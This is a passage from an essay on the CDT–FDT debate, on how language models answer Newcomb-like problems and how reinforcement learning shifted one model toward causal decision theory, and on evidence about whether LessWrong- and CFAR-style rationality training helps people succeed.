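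The low odds of facing the bomb are no answer for someone who already faces it. Schwarz observes that which theory does better depends on which cases one compares. Among people who have already received the blackmailer's letter, those who follow CDT do far better. FDT comes out ahead only if one also counts the letters its followers never received. Neither side can use the results to refute the other, because they disagree about whether those letters count.

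Schwarz also describes a case where FDT's followers do worse over a whole life. You are deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make you miserable. You have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist, even miserably. FDT therefore recommends having children, and your life goes worse than a CDT follower's. This case is more awkward for Yudkowsky than the bomb, because he defends FDT on the grounds that its followers get more of what they want.

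Builders can also change what the agent wants. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about others and has a vengeful streak. It would rather ruin a blackmailer than save itself, so a blackmailer who can predict this stays away. Yudkowsky rejected this kind of move in 2008, when he told readers to throw out a losing procedure and not to "change the definition of winning". That is sound advice for someone who already has goals, but a builder still choosing an agent's goals has less reason to follow it. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. They may arise more often for programs, which Yudkowsky and Soares note are easier to copy and predict than people.

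### What language models choose

People can ask today's language models what they would do in a decision problem, even though nobody wrote CDT or FDT into them. In December 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Among the models of the time, those that were better at this kind of reasoning were more likely to favour taking only one box, as were those that were more capable in general.

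The current version of the dataset is called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and another 130 about what the model favours. Random guessing would score 40% on the 407. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, reported in August that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. Leading models can therefore identify what each theory recommends, so the answers they favour are unlikely to result from confusion about the theories.

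In informal tests, major models have mostly chosen one box in Newcomb's problem. Every model did so in a test in June 2025, as did all seven in a test in early 2026, which covered three Chinese models (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2) and four American ones (Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5). The six that also answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke. FDT recommends both choices, but a follower of EDT who takes the craving into account would also make them.

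In one variation of the early 2026 test, box B might hold only $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers then average about $991 and two-boxers about $1,010. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Grok calculated roughly these averages and still took one box. By Yudkowsky's standard, this is the kind of mistake he warned about, because Grok stuck with a choice that usually wins in a case where it predictably loses.

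These tests used few samples, and the answers can change with the wording of the question. In another test, Claude Fable took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way and one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think. Some answers use words that are common on LessWrong, such as "Omega", which suggests that text from the forum, or similar text, influenced them, but nobody has shown that Yudkowsky's post in particular did.

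Reinforcement learning does not always produce one-boxers, so the models' training may not explain their choices. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, an experiment from 2026, found that such training can make a model less likely to one-box, even though one-boxers end up richer and reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward.

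The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 32 versions of one game. In one version, two stallholders at a fair each decide, without talking, whether to hold their prices or slash them. According to the prompt, the other stallholder is a copy of the model reading the same page. If both hold, each gets one point. If both slash, neither gets any. If only one slashes, that one gets two points and the other loses one. CDT recommends slashing, because it earns an extra point whatever the copy does. FDT generally recommends holding against an exact copy, because the copy will do the same.

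At each training step, the model played each version 16 times. The researchers scored each attempt by the average result it would get against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. Suppose that, over many attempts, the model holds its prices 90% of the time. Holding then averages 0.8 points and slashing averages 1.8. The training therefore favours slashing, and keeps favouring it as slashing becomes more common, until both copies slash and get nothing.

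After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT when asked for the correct decision theory. On DTBench's questions about what models favour, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself in this kind of game, Kimi said yes in none of 20 tries before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. Its new stated views were not consistent, though, because it still never said yes when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game.

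The researchers warn that they designed the game to make the effect easy to observe, and that ordinary training is very unlikely to reproduce it so directly. They don't know how large the effect would be in practice. They also note that stronger models have so far favoured CDT less. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their favourite theory in all 100 tries, so if this kind of training has been pushing them towards CDT, something else has outweighed it.

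A commenter under the Kimi research note applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor fills box B with a probability equal to the model's tendency to take one box. All the attempts in a group come from the same model, so they all have the same chance of finding the million, and those that take both boxes average $1,000 more. Training therefore reinforces two-boxing, so box B is full less and less often and the model ends up with less money.

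This training method repeats Greene's experiment on acts. It compares different choices while the prediction stays fixed, so it favours the choice that CDT recommends. Selecting for reward would favour one-boxers if it compared whole models, each facing predictions of its own behaviour, and kept those that earned the most. Other commenters suggested selecting between groups of models in this way, or giving all the copies in a game the same reward. With the payoffs from the fair, two stallholders who hold their prices earn two points in total, a pair in which only one holds earns one, and two who slash their prices earn none, so training on the pair's total would favour holding.

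## People who tried to live by it: did they do better?

The builder of an artificial agent can simply give it a decision rule, but people who want to decide better have to study and practise. Within a week of Yudkowsky's post on systematized winning, Scott Alexander told LessWrong's readers in *Extreme Rationality* (2009) that this effort probably hadn't helped much.

Alexander, a blogger then writing on the forum, coined the term "x-rationality" for the techniques that LessWrong and similar programmes teach beyond the good sense of an intelligent person who knows some science. He didn't dispute that good sense helps. He counted only practical benefits such as money, status, popularity and scientific discovery, and left out the pleasure of understanding things better.

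Scott Alexander found little sign that training in rationality had brought people practical benefits. Another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, had asked readers to list what the training had done for them. Only a handful answered, and most listed nothing very practical. Anna Salamon, who gave one of the few impressive lists, was surprised to see so few, because placebo effects and lucky timing alone should have produced some success stories. Alexander also looked at the followers of Alfred Korzybski, who had taught his own system of clear thinking decades earlier. The only one he knew of who had built fame and fortune on it was L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology.

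Alexander guessed that the correlation between x-rationality and success was closer to 0.1 than to 1, and perhaps 0.2 in businesses like finance. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it accounts for, so differences in x-rationality would account for about 1% of the variation in success, or 4% in finance.

Alexander mainly blamed akrasia, the failure to do what one has decided to do. If people lack willpower, better decisions won't help them much. He also thought that most people already reason well where it matters to them. They may have wild ideas about politics or religion, but they are cold and calculating about business. Similarly, studying calculus wouldn't improve good pool players' shots, even though the balls' paths obey differential equations. Finally, success depends on many other things, including height, social skills and hairstyle, and he wasn't sure that x-rationality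 mattered more than dressing well.

He proposed a test in which readers would count their conscious decisions for a week or a month, and note which ones they made rationally, which ones x-rationality had at least a one-in-three chance of changing, and whether they then did what they had decided. After trying it himself for a few days, he reported that he made fewer conscious decisions than he had thought and almost never used x-rationality in them. He also wrote the post after concluding that he ought to be studying instead.

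One reader responded by pointing to mistakes that intelligent people make all the time and that training should prevent. For example, some people spend years qualifying for a job "to make more money" without looking up what it pays or how likely they are to get it. Looking this up takes very little willpower, so akrasia doesn't explain the mistake.

### What careers can show

Ten years later Jacob Falkovich, another blogger, argued in *Is Rationalist Self-Improvement Real?* (2019) that a correlation of 0.1 would be enormous. He used a survey of readers of Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, about a quarter of whom had come from LessWrong. The correlation between coming from LessWrong and income was −0.01. When Falkovich raised the income of everyone from LessWrong by 25% in the data, the correlation rose only to 0.02, and he would have had to triple their incomes to reach 0.1. Incomes vary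 so widely that a benefit any individual would be delighted with barely changes the correlation.

This is a good point about correlations, but it doesn't show that anybody gained 25%. The actual correlation in the survey was −0.01, which is what we would expect if the training had no effect on income. We might also see this result if the training helped people who would otherwise have earned less than the blog's other readers, and we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right. Falkovich suggests that people improve by about 3% a year, which would compound to 27% over eight years, but he offers this to illustrate how self-improvement works and has no measurement of it.

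Falkovich and Alexander also disagreed about how well the community had done with Bitcoin. A LessWrong post recommended it in early 2011, when one coin cost 91 cents, and a contributor said a coin might someday be worth more than $10,000. In the survey, 15% of the readers who came from LessWrong had made over $1,000 from cryptocurrency, and 3% had made over $100,000. Alexander gave the community a C and himself an F. Falkovich gave the community an A, because he estimated that at most 1% of Americans had done as well. Many readers were also students with nothing to invest, or had joined too late, or had lost their coins when hackers robbed the Mt. Gox exchange.

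Alexander compared what the readers made with what they could have made, while Falkovich compared the readers with the general public. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the training. Young programmers who had never heard of LessWrong would have been a better comparison group, since they too were more likely than most Americans to hear about Bitcoin early.

The evidence from careers also lacks a baseline. In a 2018 discussion on LessWrong, one participant looked up what had become of the people who wrote the forum's most popular posts from 2009. They included Yudkowsky, Alexander, Salamon, who was helping to run an organisation that taught rationality, and Hal Finney, an early Bitcoin developer who had since died. The participant judged them a high-achieving group, but noted that there was no baseline to compare them with. One of the 2009 writers replied to fill a gap in the list.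 He said that he had been partying in Moscow then and now lived happily in Zurich with his wife and five children, but he didn't credit LessWrong with any of it.

People who write popular essays are likely to be able and energetic already, so their later success may have nothing to do with what they wrote about. But another participant said that LessWrong, like most self-help communities, attracts people who are struggling, and that rising from well below average to slightly above it is a large change that looks unimpressive from outside. Successful people may also post less. One man with a Stanford doctorate and a job at Netflix said he rarely posted because it took effort and brought him no benefit.

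Whether the training helped depends on how the same people would have done without it. Falkovich credits rationality with large improvements in his finances, friendships and love life. Alexander told him that Falkovich would have done equally well by putting the same intelligence and motivation into another self-improvement philosophy. Surveys of rationalists can't settle this, because they don't include a comparison group of people who wanted to join but were kept out at random.

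### Measuring the training

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that Salamon helped to found, ran four-day workshops and tried to measure their effect. Keys reports in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, written for CFAR, that 196 people filled in a survey shortly before attending a workshop between February 2014 and April 2015, and 135 of them filled it in again about a year later. The table gives some of the average changes in standard deviations. A change of +0.3 would move someone from the middle of the original group to above 62% of it.

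| Measure | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | +0.45 | yes |
| Emotions help rather than hinder | +0.41 | yes |
| Satisfaction with work or studies | +0.36 | yes |
| Conscientiousness | +0.24 | yes |
| Happiness | +0.19 | yes |
| Satisfaction with life as a whole | +0.17 | yes |
| Solving a reasoning puzzle | +0.19 | no |
| Income | +0.05 | no |
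| Hours of productive work | −0.10 | no |

The two largest changes were in participants' own descriptions of habits that the workshop recommends. Keys gives these two results less weight because the workshop may have taught participants which answers sound good. Income, which is harder to exaggerate, hardly changed, though a year is a short time to raise it. The share of participants in a romantic relationship, a fairly concrete measure, rose from 58% before the workshop to 67% afterwards.

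The puzzle tested reasoning directly. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Of those who saw the puzzle before the workshop, 34% solved it, compared with 43% of those who saw it afterwards. Each participant saw it only once, which split them into two groups too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

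The study had no control group, because CFAR would have had to find people who wanted to attend and then turn them away for a year. Keys instead tested other explanations for the gains. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 standard deviations a year in people's twenties, much less than the 0.24 he found. If participants had been improving steadily anyway, those who waited longer before the second survey should have improved more, but they hadn't. If the 61 people who never answered the second survey didn't change, the true effects would be 69% as large as measured, which would reduce the gain in life satisfaction to about 0.12.

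These checks make ordinary ageing an unlikely explanation. They do less to rule out the possibility that people sign up for a workshop when they have already decided to change their lives. Keys asked five CFAR staff whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point, and their guesses averaged near the middle, but this is weak evidence. A small randomized trial that CFAR ran in 2012 also found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could handle problems. But it measured many outcomes in few people, so some were likely to look significant by chance.

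Spending time with other rationalists may matter as much as learning the techniques. In an earlier analysis of LessWrong's 2013 reader survey, Keys, who posts on the forum as "Dan from CFAR", found that people who had friends from LessWrong or had attended a workshop reported more benefits than others. Reading and posting online had a weaker and less consistent link with benefits. In a later answer to the forum question *Is there some kind of metric tracking net positive impact*, a user judged that CFAR was generally good for those who attended but did somewhat poorly on its main goals. CFAR had wanted to build a community able to solve important problems in the world, and the survey didn't try to measure that.

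Stronger evidence comes from outside the rationalist community. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomized trials with 759 mostly young firms in Milan, Turin and London. All the founders took a free business course and learned the same tools, such as customer surveys. Half also learned to reason like scientists by stating a theory of why their business should work, deriving predictions from it, and testing them. One electronics seller, for example, theorized that customers don't understand technology and only want their problem solved. He advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and they sold much better than the cards he advertised in the usual way.

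The founders who learned to reason like scientists were 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their project during the study, and did so sooner. They were also more likely to make exactly one major change of direction, and less likely to make more than two. They earned about €7,000 more on average, in a sample whose average revenue was under €16,000. The revenue result is less reliable than the result on abandoned projects, because many firms earned nothing while one earned almost €1.5 million, and only the Turin trial showed a significant difference by itself.

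The other founders also took a course, so the difference isn't just the effect of attending one. This is the kind of test Yudkowsky's standard requires, but it covered a method for one kind of problem, taught with feedback from an instructor. It did not test the wider training that Alexander doubted.

The results on abandoned projects fit a suggestion in *When is rationality useful?*, a 2019 blog post, that such training helps people avoid mistakes more than it helps them produce good work. Its author expects little benefit for entrepreneurs, though, because they deal with so many unpredictable details. Camuffo and colleagues count abandoning a project as a good outcome because they think the training helps founders recognise weak ideas. That is plausible, but nobody can know what the abandoned projects would have earned.

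### Should success be the measure at all?

Luke Muehlhauser, a LessWrong contributor, argued in 2012 that "actual winning" is a weak measure of rationality. He started from the usual definition in cognitive science, which takes its standards from logic, probability theory and decision theory. By that definition, rationality depends on whether a person's beliefs and choices are consistent with one another. Someone who thinks that only physical things exist and also believes in psychic powers is irrational, even if they are rich. It is also possible to reason perfectly and still fail for lack of money, intelligence or willpower.

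Muehlhauser accepted that rationality predicts success, but only weakly, at least at the levels anyone can currently teach. He joked that inheriting a billion dollars would be a more reliable way to succeed.

Several readers objected to treating willpower like money or intelligence, because they thought people who know what they should do and don't do it are falling short in rationality itself. Yudkowsky agrees, and counts overcoming this failing, known as akrasia, as part of the art of rationality. His definition of instrumental rationality supports these readers, since a plan that the planner won't carry out doesn't serve the planner's goals. Inherited money and talent are different because nobody gets them by choosing well. Falkovich says that he and his friends use their clearer moments to make plans that allow for weak willpower.

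Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, made a more practical case against the slogan in his 2023 essay *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*. He grants that the slogan was once a useful warning against rituals of cognition, but he worries about what happens when people use success in life to decide what to practise or teach.

Success comes slowly, and luck and circumstance affect it far more than any single technique does. In Keys's figures, life satisfaction rose by 0.17 standard deviations after CFAR's workshops. A teacher who compared trained and untrained people once would need about 550 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. One person looking back over one year has almost no chance of telling whether a technique worked.

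Arnold also points out that many ways of winning have little to do with reasoning, and that the best plan is often to copy one's neighbours and work hard. A course that teaches whatever helps people win therefore tends to become general self-help, and he thinks this happened to some extent. The emphasis on personal problems attracted people who had them, and drew attention away from hard questions that nobody yet knew how to answer. Alexander had said much the same in 2018, when he wanted to drop the slogan. He thought a sensible suggestion about decision theory had turned the community into a self-help group, although its members' strength was working out what is true.

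Arnold's most serious worry is about truth. If winning is all that matters, people will ask whether it can be rational to believe something false because it helps. Arnold thinks this may occasionally be rational for an individual, but that a group shouldn't organise itself around the idea. Its first members may have learned to reason carefully before making exceptions. Those who join later, attracted by the promise of winning, may never learn, and then they can't judge whether they are winning either. Arnold is reporting what he has seen in his own community and gives no figures, but the mechanism is believable, because losing accurate beliefs would also hide the damage.

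Arnold prefers to define rationality as the study and practice of ways of thinking that lead to better beliefs and better decisions. This study is most useful when information is scarce and common wisdom is inadequate, as it was early in the coronavirus pandemic. Arnold thinks rationalists handled those first months well but then stayed in stressful lockdowns for too long. One reader said he had come to rationality for a purpose and would drop it if something else served that purpose better. Arnold replied that this might be fine. He wrote that the winning move may be the rational one, but that doesn't mean studying rationality helped anyone find it.

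A financial trader objected in the comments that copying one's neighbours *is* rational when it works, and that people should choose fields with fast, accurate feedback, such as poker or trading. The first point makes "rational" cover every good choice, which leaves open what a student of rationality should practise. The second is good advice for those who can follow it, but many of LessWrong's readers had chosen to work on a problem with hardly any such feedback.

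That problem is AI alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. In July 2025 a contributor complained that a forum devoted to winning ought to study how to win at alignment. The contributor argued that getting ten other people to work on the problem is more efficient than spending three years or more on a doctorate to research it yourself. By the same reasoning, the contributor held that Elon Musk can do more for alignment than the respected researcher Paul Christiano, because Musk can hire a lot of researchers.

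Arnold answered that people had tried this many times. They had got Musk interested in 2014, which Arnold believes helped bring about OpenAI, a company he thinks has been very bad for the world. Later, Sam Bankman-Fried seemed to be on his way to real power, then destroyed $8 billion. In Arnold's experience, a focus on winning leads before long to power-seeking and poor reasoning. The contributor replied that these failures were a reason to look harder for strategies that don't backfire. Neither could settle the matter with results, because nobody can yet observe whether any of these efforts made a good outcome more likely.

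### When nobody sees the result

Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni argued in November 2024 that "winning" can't guide how people form beliefs and make decisions in such cases. They considered four possible meanings of the word.

Doing better might mean avoiding sure losses. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. They will then have spent $1.20 to get $1 back, whatever the weather. Philosophers use arguments like this to show that a person's probabilities should be consistent with each other. But someone who gives rain a 90% chance and someone who gives it 10% can both avoid a sure loss, so this test can't show which of them to believe.

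Avoiding sure losses doesn't require exact probabilities. A person might say only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 70%, rule out any plan that does worse than some alternative at every probability in that range, and pick freely among the rest. Clifton and DiGiovanni point to a version of this rule that avoids sure losses. A commenter asked whether someone who made a fresh plan each day could still suffer a sure loss. The answer was yes, unless they also ruled out plans that had looked worse from their earlier point of view.

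Winning might instead mean doing well in the long run. Someone who tries many strategies, records the results and keeps using the best one will, under suitable conditions, approach the best possible performance. This requires seeing the results and being able to try again. A poker player can do both, but someone trying to prevent an AI catastrophe sees only indirect signs of whether a measure is helping and may get no second attempt if it fails.

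A third possibility is to trust whatever has worked before. A good record in one area counts in another only if success has similar causes in both. Gut feeling, for example, is a fairly good guide to other people's characters but a bad one to share prices. The belief that the causes are similar needs support too, and if the support is that such beliefs have worked in the past, we have to ask again whether that record applies here. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that the support must eventually come from something other than a record of success.

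Last, a method might count as winning if it recommends what already seems sensible. People had told the authors, for example, that a theory must be wrong if it leaves you clueless about whether trying to do good does any good. The authors reply that this judges a method by whether people like its advice rather than by what happens when they follow it, which abandons the original idea of judging methods by their consequences.

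The authors think people also need principles accepted for other reasons, such as Occam's razor, which gives simpler explanations more weight. Where such principles don't settle a question, they prefer to suspend judgement, and they admit that this may leave them unable to say which actions make the distant future better.

One commenter tried to show that even people in that position can have some guidance. Suppose you have no idea whether a cause does good, and you are about to read a report that is equally likely to raise or lower your opinion of it. Giving $2,000 if the report is favourable and nothing if it isn't looks better than giving $1,000 either way. The reply was that this compares two ways of using the report but doesn't show that reading it is better than doing something else, since research also has side effects.

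Other readers complained that the essay attacked a view nobody held. One knew of nobody who thought that avoiding sure losses was enough to settle what to do, and Arnold couldn't tell whom the authors were arguing with. The authors replied that they had described a common way of arguing, not a complete theory that somebody defends. They said people often told them to choose whichever beliefs or decision theory "perform best", as if it were clear what that meant. They conceded that they should have cited examples.

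The reply is fair, because the argument applies to anyone who stops at "whatever wins", even if they wouldn't defend that as a theory. The July 2025 post, eight months later, is a good example. It proposed comparing all the strategies for alignment and choosing the most efficient, but measured efficiency by how many researchers each one would put to work. That measure assumes that more researchers would make AI safer, which Arnold disputed.
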